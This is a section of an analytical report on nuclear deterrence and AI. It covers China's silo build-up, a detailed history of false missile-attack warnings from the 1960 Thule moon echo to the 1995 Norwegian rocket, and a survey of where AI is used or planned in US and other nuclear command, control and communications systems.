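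The choice of weapons also suggests other causes. China has built some 320 silos in open desert, where satellites can photograph them. A government worried mainly about sensors finding its launchers would be unlikely to do that. The silos make more sense as a way to give an attacker more targets and to launch quickly. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports the Pentagon's view that the loaded silos are very likely meant for launch on warning. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that relying on silos leaves China more exposed to a disarming strike than its warhead numbers suggest. That is true if China waits until after an attack to launch, but much less so if it launches before the incoming missiles land.

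AI has since become an additional worry. Another article from the Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese experts think AI could strengthen counterforce by detecting targets and sorting data. They also see US decisions to add AI to its NC3 system as a threat to China's second strike. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that Chinese experts are raising concerns about AI while China pursues similar capabilities. Official Chinese statements emphasise missile defence more than AI. China's November 2025 white paper, described in Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, accuses the United States of deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and strategic offence.

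Some US officials and analysts reject Zhang's explanation and think China wants parity with the United States or a force with which to coerce its neighbours. Warhead numbers alone don't show which explanation is right, because a larger force would serve all of these aims. *Red alert*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, calls the build-up an emergency-level threat but also describes the silo field at Hami as a "survivable second-strike fortress". Chinese leaders may see such a force as insurance, and Americans can still see it as a new danger even when both agree on its purpose.

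Missile defence explains Russia's new weapons better than AI does. In 2018 President Putin presented several of them, including the Poseidon torpedo, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a manoeuvrable glide warhead, as an answer to the 2002 US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Each would approach in a way that existing interceptors are poorly placed to stop. Poseidon might also improve survivability, because in theory it could wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz notes that analysts dispute whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment. Horowitz also suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons may come from the weakness of its conventional forces.

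### Gottemoeller's warning and remedies

In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, predicted that cheap sensors and AI would expose submarines and mobile launchers within 20 to 25 years. She expected this to happen to the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France at about the same time, because all five would keep up with the technology. The pressure to "use it or lose it", which now applies mainly to missiles in silos, would then apply to every weapon.

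Her date looks too early for submarines, because it rested partly on quantum sensors, which Sanchez's more recent study found unlikely to help. Her suggestion that equal exposure could be stabilising is also doubtful. If neither side can protect its weapons, both have low thresholds for striking first, and Ellsberg expected mutual fear to be most dangerous under those conditions. Her warning about the transition, when one country may be exposed before its rivals are, is more convincing.

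Her military remedies are active defences, better concealment and decoys, electronic countermeasures, and weapons that can withstand more damage. She doubts these measures would be enough by themselves and also proposes negotiations. States could declare each other's retaliatory forces a sanctuary and promise not to target them. They could exchange information about those forces and set up faster, more secure links between leaders. They could also limit some technologies and weapons, using the new sensors to check compliance.

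A promise not to target something is easy to break, since a state could load new targets into its missiles without anyone noticing. A rule keeping attack submarines out of certain waters would be easier to monitor, at least for a country with its own sensors there. Some of her remedies also conflict. Arms-control treaties have traditionally forbidden interference with the satellites used to check compliance, and she suggests extending this protection to the new sensors. But the same satellites could track mobile launchers, so a country that agreed not to jam or deceive them would give up some of its best ways to hide its launchers.

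### Confidence and automation

Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that states will take fewer risks with AI if they are confident in their second strike, the ability to retaliate after any attack. That ability lets them use slow procedures with people at every step. A state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders within minutes has more reason to automate its warning system, delegate launch authority or accept software it has not fully tested.

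He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States. Authoritarian leaders may have another motive, because automation reduces their dependence on soldiers who might disobey. Fast conventional warfare could add to the temptation if leaders fear losing before they have time to make a considered decision.

If Horowitz is right, a country that gets better at tracking a rival's weapons makes itself less safe, because the rival may respond by trusting machines that fail. But he acknowledges that there is little evidence yet. China has worked to shorten its reaction time, as the argument predicts, but it also agreed with the United States in 2024 that people should control nuclear weapons. Militaries also have strong reasons to resist unreliable automation, since they want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving up control.

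### Would leaders believe in perfect tracking?

There is a strong case that no leader would act on a claim to have found all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Lalwani gives the example of a president who is told that AI has located all of China's weapons. Horowitz agrees that an attacker would probably hesitate, because so much could go wrong in tracking and hitting moving launchers.

This is a good reason to doubt that better tracking would lead to a deliberate attack in peacetime, but a much weaker reason to expect the exposed state to stay calm. If Chinese leaders thought there was a 10% chance that the United States could find all their launchers, they would be reckless to ignore it, even though a US president would be foolish to attack on those odds. Gottemoeller notes that the United States has prepared to face a disarming strike for almost 70 years without knowing how real the danger was.

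Leaders may not always be so sceptical. Horowitz expects people to overestimate a new technology at first, then trust it too little, and only later judge it accurately. The first stage is the most dangerous, because leaders who overrate their ability to track a rival's weapons might take more chances in a crisis. For example, they might press the rival harder because they think its arsenal matters less, even if they never intend a nuclear attack.

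### "Left of launch"

Planners call actions that stop a missile before it fires "left of launch", because they picture an attack as a timeline running from left to right. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, who wanted a more affordable approach to missile defence. The term now covers cyber attacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers and facilities. The New Republic says the approach worked against North Korean missile tests under President Obama, though other analysts have doubted how many of the test failures came from sabotage rather than poor engineering.

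Destroying a missile on the ground is attractive because the missile cannot then release decoys and the defender needs no interceptor for it. But the defender has to know where the missile is and believe that it is about to fire. AI could supply both judgements by tracking launchers and predicting an attack. In the model, tracking lowers Lf and a prediction of attack raises p, so together they push a leader towards striking first.

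The predictions may be much less reliable than they seem. Rhombus Power, which sells AI forecasting to the US Air Force, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and about 25,000 (78%) were correct. That rate gives little idea of how well the software would recognise preparations for a nuclear attack, because there are no real cases to check it against.

Other countries see these operations as part of a first strike. The 2019 US missile defence review grouped attacks on launchers with interceptors and protective measures, and Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists said this amounted to a first-strike capability. General Guetlein has since said left-of-launch attacks will be part of Golden Dome, and Russia and China have objected in a joint statement. The United States could reasonably reply that it needs such options against North Korea, but Russia and China cannot be sure it would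 use the same sensors, software and missiles only against a small arsenal.

### Conventional strikes near nuclear forces

A conventional war could unintentionally threaten nuclear weapons. Press notes that almost every major US campaign since 1991 has begun by attacking radars, communications and leaders. Many nuclear states use some of the same networks for conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on one may damage the other. The attacker may also misidentify a site, or kill officials who have a role in nuclear decisions. Command systems have few critical sites, probably only a few dozen even in the United States.

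Such damage is more dangerous for states that plan to use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional war they are losing, as Press says Russia, Pakistan and North Korea do. They need to follow the battle, choose targets and control limited strikes, which demands far more of a command system than a single order to retaliate. Their leaders may therefore feel pressure to act after fairly light damage. Press would be surprised if a major war in Korea did not become nuclear.

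Attacks on nuclear forces do not always lead to escalation. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons to Ukraine's 2025 attack on its bombers. It still had its missiles and submarines, so losing bombers did not threaten its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

India and Pakistan came closer to the danger that Press describes. During four days of fighting in May 2025, India struck Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. It also struck an air base at Sargodha, close to the Kirana Hills, where analysts believe Pakistan has nuclear storage tunnels. Reports spread that India had hit the hills themselves. The Indian Air Force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation.

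Analysts also disagree about why India struck the Nur Khan air base. Some think India was hinting that it could attack Pakistan's nuclear command, while others point out that the base was a valuable target because it houses transport and refuelling aircraft. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that during the attack Pakistani officers had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

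AI might help in such a crisis by showing that a suspicious movement is harmless. Rhombus officials say their software helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. This is the company's account of its own product, but the idea is plausible when analysts have hours to study a base. AI would help much less when an officer has 45 seconds to judge whether a missile is nuclear, because conventional and nuclear warheads can look the same on radar.

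## What does the history of false missile warnings show?

Early-warning systems have given false warnings of nuclear attack several times. The causes included the rising moon, a test program, a faulty computer chip, sunlight on clouds and a research rocket. Each time, people recognised the error before anyone launched a weapon, usually within minutes. Historians still disagree about how close some of these cases came to disaster, and about how much the safeguards helped to prevent it.

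### How often warnings were false

The best figures come from a Senate investigation of the US system, reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). The report describes three levels of emergency telephone conference between command posts. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, ran the main warning centre. Its duty officers called a missile display conference whenever a sensor picked up something that needed explaining. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, and crews began to protect their aircraft. The third level, a missile attack conference, would have added the president.

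| Conferences | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers were therefore assessing a possible threat about every five days in 1979, and every two or three days in 1980. Most of these assessments were unavoidable, because infrared satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch also picked up other sources of heat. NORAD staff estimated that computers or communications equipment alone produced a false report two or three times a year.

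Two of the four threat assessment conferences had simple physical causes. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was put on the conference call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the radar had shown the missile landing 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast.

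In March 1980, a Soviet submarine force fired four real missiles in training, and computers calculated that one could land in an area that included part of North America. The conference ended about five minutes later, when officers established that the missiles had landed in Soviet territory.

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960 a new US radar at Thule, in Greenland, detected the moon rising over Norway and reported it as a massive Soviet attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the system's stated certainty as 99.9%.

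A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent out many more pulses. If the computer matches the echo to one of those later pulses, it places the object thousands of kilometres away instead of hundreds of thousands. The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric effects, but the designers had not accounted for echoes from the moon.

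The radar had been operating for less than a week. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, budget limits led the Air Force to open the site with four search radars but without the tracking radar, which was meant partly to reduce false alarms. Builders did not finish the tracking radar until July 1961. A 1961 NORAD history shows that the Pentagon was not due to get its own display of the radar's warnings until November 1961, so in 1960 it depended on other command posts to pass on an alarm.

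Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says NORAD went to its maximum alert level, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says only that officers quickly understood the report was false. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* retells the best-known version, in which NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon reasoned that the Soviet Union would not attack the country its leader was visiting. Engineers later changed the system to reject echoes from the moon.

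On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar station in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and they took the two together for a real missile. There was little time to check, and NORAD confirmed the mistake only when nothing exploded. This is probably the most worrying US case, because it happened when leaders had good reason to expect an attack.

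### The test data of 9 November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow entered the live warning display. The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls that account a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that no one had been able to reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

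*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the incident to President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none, and the infrared satellites had detected no launches. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed such contradictions within a minute because they received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD's computers. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

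By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown's memo is the better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks of the false alarm and had access to the records, though he had an interest in reassuring the president.

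Robert Gates, a White House official who later became defense secretary, gave the most dramatic account. He recalled Brzezinski, the national security adviser, describing three telephone calls from Odom. In the first, Odom reported some 250 missiles, and in the second, 2,200. In the third, a minute before Brzezinski planned to wake Carter, Odom said that other warning systems had detected nothing. By then Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. These events are hard to fit into the six minutes that Brown describes, and Gates was repeating the story years later. But if his account is roughly right, Brzezinski was preparing to recommend retaliation after officers elsewhere had begun to doubt the warning.

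Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". US officials replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, privately thought Brezhnev had a point. He wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but had been refused the money. Afterwards it got a test centre outside its headquarters, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Brown had meanwhile told Carter that new rules on connecting test computers had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes test data entering the live system as real on 5 and 6 March 1980. On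 the first day a radar's computer confused a simulated target with a real one, and on the second an operator set a switch wrongly. Staff watching the tests spotted both errors at once, so no forces reacted.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack, but still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's screens showed an attack too.

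NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip had begun randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. Nothing in the system compared the outgoing message with the data NORAD had received, and NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending.

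Hart and Goldwater list three clues that convinced officers within minutes that the warning was false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The response still did not stop immediately. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon, the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off before an officer halted it. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because its crew was following the procedure for a threat assessment conference.

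Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack warning reappeared. Bomber crews started their engines again. The GAO counts this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, states that officers kept the response below that level. Brown later wrote to Carter that further tests had failed to make the chip malfunction again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

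NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning, and added software to check outgoing messages and a screen to display them. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with direct sensor data before alerting crews. These changes were sensible, but they addressed a fault that had already occurred. In 1985 the GAO found that NORAD had addressed the known causes but that false events were still occurring.

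### RYAN and the Soviet satellites, 1983

Soviet leaders were also afraid of missing a real attack. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike the agency's main objective, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad had to report possible signs of preparation, such as lights on late in government offices, blood donation drives and unusual movements by officials.

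RYAN also included a computer model, one of the earliest known attempts to calculate the danger of a nuclear attack. A US intelligence review board described it in a secret 1990 report. The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors into a score for Soviet power, with the United States fixed at 100. Its designers chose factors they thought had been decisive in the Second World War. They considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45.

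The model's users needed to know whether US leaders intended to attack. A falling score might mean that the Soviet economy was in trouble, but it was not evidence of US intentions. No one could check the model's thresholds either, because no nuclear-armed state had ever suffered a nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said that because Moscow had asked for alarming signs, his colleagues abroad reported ones they did not believe. Moscow then treated these reports as evidence that its fears were justified.

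US-Soviet relations were especially bad by September 1983. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. On 26 September a new Soviet satellite warning system reported one US missile launch, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that Soviet engineers, unlike the Americans, designed their satellites to watch for launches across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. This was supposed to avoid false alarms from the ground. But around the autumn equinox, the sun, a satellite and a US missile field lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds into the sensor. The system's software identified the reflections as missiles.

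Petrov doubted the alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he did not trust the new system. He made his decision within about five minutes, before ground radars could have confirmed an attack. He later put the chances that the alarm was real at about even. The radars then showed nothing. Engineers investigated and adjusted the system, and satellites in a different orbit later gave it a second view. Petrov received a reprimand for not keeping his log during the alarm.

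Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) relays his later statement that he defied protocol by not passing on the alert. Russia's mission to the United Nations objected in 2006 that no one person could have started or prevented a war, because a launch needed confirmation from several systems. The mission had an interest in saying so, but its description fits what is known of Soviet procedures. Petrov was therefore probably not the only safeguard against a launch. But he did stop a false report from reaching ill and frightened leaders as a real one, when they would have had only a few minutes to find the error.

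In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had long feared that an exercise might conceal a real attack. Soviet aircraft largely stopped flying in central Europe, and on 9 November US satellites photographed fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising the US alert in response.

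The CIA concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. The 1990 review board disagreed and found that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The National Security Archive's documents show that members of the Politburo, the military and the intelligence services feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees". The historian Simon Miles argues that the war scare is largely a myth, because Soviet-bloc intelligence followed the exercise closely and understood what it was.

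Armed aircraft show that Soviet commanders took precautions, but not that their leaders expected an attack that week. The precautions were still dangerous, because US forces might have matched them. The review board thought the US officers who didn't respond had made the right decision by instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviets were.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier research rockets and climbed to about 1,450 km. Its path and separating stages looked to a Russian radar crew like those of a missile launched from a US submarine. A single missile could have been the start of a larger attack, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia might have blinded its radars.

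Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. The alarm went up the chain of command and activated the briefcase through which President Boris Yeltsin could authorise a nuclear launch. Yeltsin consulted the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Within several minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch.

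This is the only known false alarm in which a leader's launch briefcase is reported to have been activated. Bruce Blair considered it a serious danger because Russia's procedures left Yeltsin so little time. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator, thought that the system had behaved normally and that Russia would not have launched over a single missile. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, but this does not settle how dangerous the incident was, because activating the briefcase only let him follow events and consult. Fairly good relations between Russia and the United States also reduced the danger, because they meant a surprise attack made little sense.

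Norway and Russia improved how they passed on launch notices. In 2000 the United States and Russia also agreed to build a centre in Moscow for sharing early-warning data, but it never opened.

### Why a second sensor helps, and when it doesn't

Suppose two kinds of sensor each wrongly show an attack ten times a year, for ten minutes at a time. If their errors are independent, two false alarms overlap when they start within ten minutes of each other, a window of 20 minutes around each alarm. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the expected number of overlaps is:

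10 × 10 × 20 ÷ 525,600 ≈ 0.004 a year

That is about one every 260 years, compared with 20 single-sensor alarms every year, which is why requiring two kinds of sensor to agree is so valuable.

The rule would not have been enough in 1979 or 1980. The sensors worked correctly, but the computers that combined and passed on their data introduced errors. One faulty computer could have shown a satellite detection and a radar track that agreed but were both false. Officers found the errors because they had direct lines to some of the sensors. A second source protects against a false alarm only if it reaches the people judging the warning by a separate route. If an AI summarises sensor data for them, they also need a route to the data that bypasses the AI.

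Political context is a less reliable check. It helped in 1960 and 1995, when an attack seemed implausible. In September 1983 it made an attack seem more plausible, because Soviet leaders already feared a US strike. Petrov relied instead on the small number of missiles reported.

### Sagan and the case that the checks worked

Brown concluded in 1979 that the warning system was fundamentally sound because it corrected errors before they could spread. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980. Although the computers had failed, people had judged the data correctly. They thought it was reasonable to start bomber engines because the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape a real attack, and many more steps were required before a nuclear mission.

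The political scientist Scott Sagan reached a darker conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious failures are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, as nuclear warning systems are. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways that no one has foreseen, and tight coupling means that one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in.

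According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He also thought that officials had learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual for faults of design and organisation.

The details of the US cases support him. Safety measures helped to cause several of the alarms: the test software of 1979, the line-checking message of 3 June 1980 and the search for the fault on 6 June. The refusal to pay for a separate test computer was an organisational failure, and test data got into the live system again within four months of Brown's assurance. But the organisation did learn something. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, and the staff running the March tests warned everyone in advance.

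Brown and the senators make a good case that neither alarm came close to causing a launch. But their case is harder to extend to other circumstances, because it depends on officers having working sensors, direct lines and several minutes in which nothing else was going wrong. Hart and Goldwater themselves asked whether the same staff could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data. Blair also worried that the option to launch while under attack, which US planners adopted in the late 1970s, weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

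### What a record without a launch can prove

This section has described eight alarms that reached senior commanders or might have done: those of 1960, 1962, October and November 1979, March and June 1980, 1983 and 1995. Suppose that each had the same chance of leading to a launch, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all eight would be:

| Chance of a launch per alarm | Chance of no launch in eight |
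|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

The record is therefore good evidence against the idea that each alarm had an even chance of causing a launch. But it is not enough to distinguish a 1% risk per alarm from a 5% risk, and that difference becomes large over a long period. The chance of getting through 50 such alarms without a launch would be about 61% if the risk were 1%, and about 8% if it were 5%.

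The risk also varied from one alarm to another. An alarm during the Cuban missile crisis must have been more dangerous than one during a calm period, and there have been too few crisis alarms to estimate that risk from experience. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty, because most of the detailed records are American and other nuclear states may have had alarms that no one outside knows about. Additional alarms would suggest that each one carried less risk, since none led to a launch, but would also mean that the world had faced that risk more often.

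The record is weakest as evidence that people can tell a real attack from a false alarm. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all without looking would have been right every time.

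## Where is AI used in nuclear command systems, and why do militaries want it?

The computers that showed false attacks in 1979 and 1980 followed fixed rules, and much of the software in nuclear command systems still works that way. Militaries now want to add programs that learn from data. US commanders have said so openly but have disclosed much less about what they have installed.

Two studies give the fullest accounts of the American system. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the software in several parts of it and infers from official statements where AI will probably be used next. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) sorts possible uses by how dangerous they would be. The table combines these accounts with statements by US officers and other analysts.

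| Function | Automation long in use | Newer AI in use or being tested | Planned, proposed or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Programs that recognise a missile's heat or radar track | Experiments in tracking missiles through clutter | Filtering out sunlight and space debris |
| Assessment | Software that calculates where and when a missile will land | Combined display of data from over 300 sensors | Separating real warheads from decoys |
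| Planning and targeting | Flight-path calculations for prepared strikes | Planning of routes and equipment | Target lists that change as launchers move |
| Advice to leaders | Displays of prepared options | Decision support tools in development | Simulations of an opponent's response |
| Sending orders | Software that composes coded launch messages | No specific example | Choosing the safest route for a message |
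| Maintenance and cyber defence | Automatic reports on which weapons are ready | Predicting faults; protecting networks | Networks that repair themselves under attack |

### Warning and assessment

Early warning was the first part of nuclear command to use automation. The radars that began scanning for Soviet missiles in 1960 automatically removed clutter from their signals. By the 1970s, software was distinguishing missile exhaust from other heat sources in satellite data. Today's programs still use rules to identify a launch and calculate the missile's path, and people then check the results. A US system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines data from different sensors and estimates the type of threat. Other software compares each track with intelligence databases to help officers decide whether an alarm is genuine.

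There is less evidence of newer AI at this stage. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile paths in cluttered data, according to Hays. NORAD's Pathfinder program merges military, commercial and government data from previously separate systems so that operators can assess threats faster. The Institute for Security and Technology presents Pathfinder as part of nuclear early warning, but does not say whether it has any role in judging a missile attack.

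Saltini and colleagues assume that AI will soon combine satellite and radar data to reduce false alarms and confirm real threats earlier. This is a reasonable forecast given what commanders say they want, but it may not come true.

### Plans, targets and advice

Nuclear planners traditionally prepared a set of strike options in advance, with fixed flight paths and supply arrangements. In 2022 a Pentagon review of nuclear policy listed "adaptive nuclear planning" among the five essential functions of NC3. AI could help revise plans as intelligence arrives. If a satellite showed that a launcher had left its base, software might move the launcher up the target list, assign a different weapon to it and prepare the firing data for officers to review. Saltini and colleagues expect militaries to use AI this way but cannot show that any already do.

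General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces, gave a simpler example in 2024. If a president asked how to carry out a particular plan, Cotton said, he would rather offer options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) also quotes him as saying that AI could speed up intelligence work and status reports on his forces.

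By June 2026 some of this had begun. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said his teams were increasingly using AI to speed up planning for routing and asset management, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans faster and sooner with AI* (2026). This confirms that STRATCOM uses AI in planning, but the planning he described may not have been for nuclear war. STRATCOM also supplies surveillance and intelligence to other commands, and Correll was speaking alongside the head of the command that transports US troops and equipment.

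Command centres already have software for advising leaders, which quickly displays options and their consequences. Cotton said in October 2024 that STRATCOM was developing decision support tools that use AI but leave people in charge. Hays imagines software that simulates, in close to real time, how an opponent might react to each US move, much like a war game. But Hays also finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the points in NC3 where people make critical decisions.

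The evidence on language models is more indirect. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that researchers with security clearances at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories would test its reasoning models. Anthropic had begun a classified project with the government in 2024 to study how its models performed on nuclear subjects and what risks they posed. Saltini and colleagues treat these projects as signs that advanced AI is very probably already entering NC3. The signs are weak because the laboratories design and maintain warheads but do not run the command system.

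### Orders, repairs and cyber defence

Once a president decides to launch, software can already compose the authenticated message to the crews. Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at the Air Force command that runs US bombers and land-based missiles, wants AI to choose the message's route as well. Signals in a future network might travel in 100 directions, some compromised, and Neuman said no human operator could work out which was safest.

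Hays rates this kind of rerouting as a medium risk, because it might accidentally leave out someone who should be part of the decision. Hays is more wary of AI in permissive action links, the electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Designers meant these locks to slow the process and allow a last human check, and software built for speed would undermine that.

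Maintenance is a much less dangerous use of AI. A program can learn what a radio transmitter's readings look like in the days before it fails, so that engineers can replace a part early. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that AI tools already do this in NC3. But in 2025 Colonel Ryan Rose of the US Space Force described it as something AI could do, which suggests that its use was uneven at best. Similar programs could look for unusual activity on a network as part of cyber defence. Rose thought that what they found about opponents might also be useful to decision-makers, so a program bought for a routine job could begin to influence larger decisions.

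Participants in a Washington meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026 also worried that AI adopted for lower-risk uses could spread into more sensitive ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises the meeting, recommends starting with lower-risk uses such as maintenance while preventing this "function creep". Participants thought that research on warheads might carry fairly little risk, while advice on nuclear decisions could carry extreme risk.

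### A low priority for now

In June 2026, the defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said nuclear work had not stopped, and gave cyber defence of NC3 as an example of progress.

Their judgement fits the rest of the public evidence better than the claim that advanced AI is already widespread in NC3, but it may soon be out of date. The Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026, and the United States is replacing much of its Cold War command equipment with digital systems, which will make AI easier to add.

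Specialists also disagree about whether NC3 already uses AI, partly because they define AI differently. Participants in the February meeting assumed that parts of the system already used it. Five months earlier, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, had found no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Shanahan was thinking mainly of modern learning systems. If rule-based warning software counts as AI, nuclear states have used AI for decades.

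### Russia, China, Britain and France

There is much less public information about other countries. The broadest comparison is *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a report for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. The think tank commissioned non-governmental experts to survey what officials and analysts in the four countries had written. Most of what they found is about where AI would be useful, which is weak evidence that anyone has installed it.

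The survey's account of Russia relies on analysts rather than official documents. They say AI is already used to guard fixed and mobile sites, protect patrol routes and support everyday military decisions. Some want AI throughout the command structure instead of in separate tasks, and some think it could have a role in sending launch orders semi-automatically. The survey does not show how much of this applies to nuclear forces.

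Chinese official sources call for better strategic early warning and name command and decision-making as a major area for military AI. They also identify targeting and missile guidance as possible uses. But Chinese analysts have said the technology is too immature to support nuclear decisions. China may be able to install new software more easily than the United States or Russia, because its command system is simpler and has less Cold War equipment to replace.

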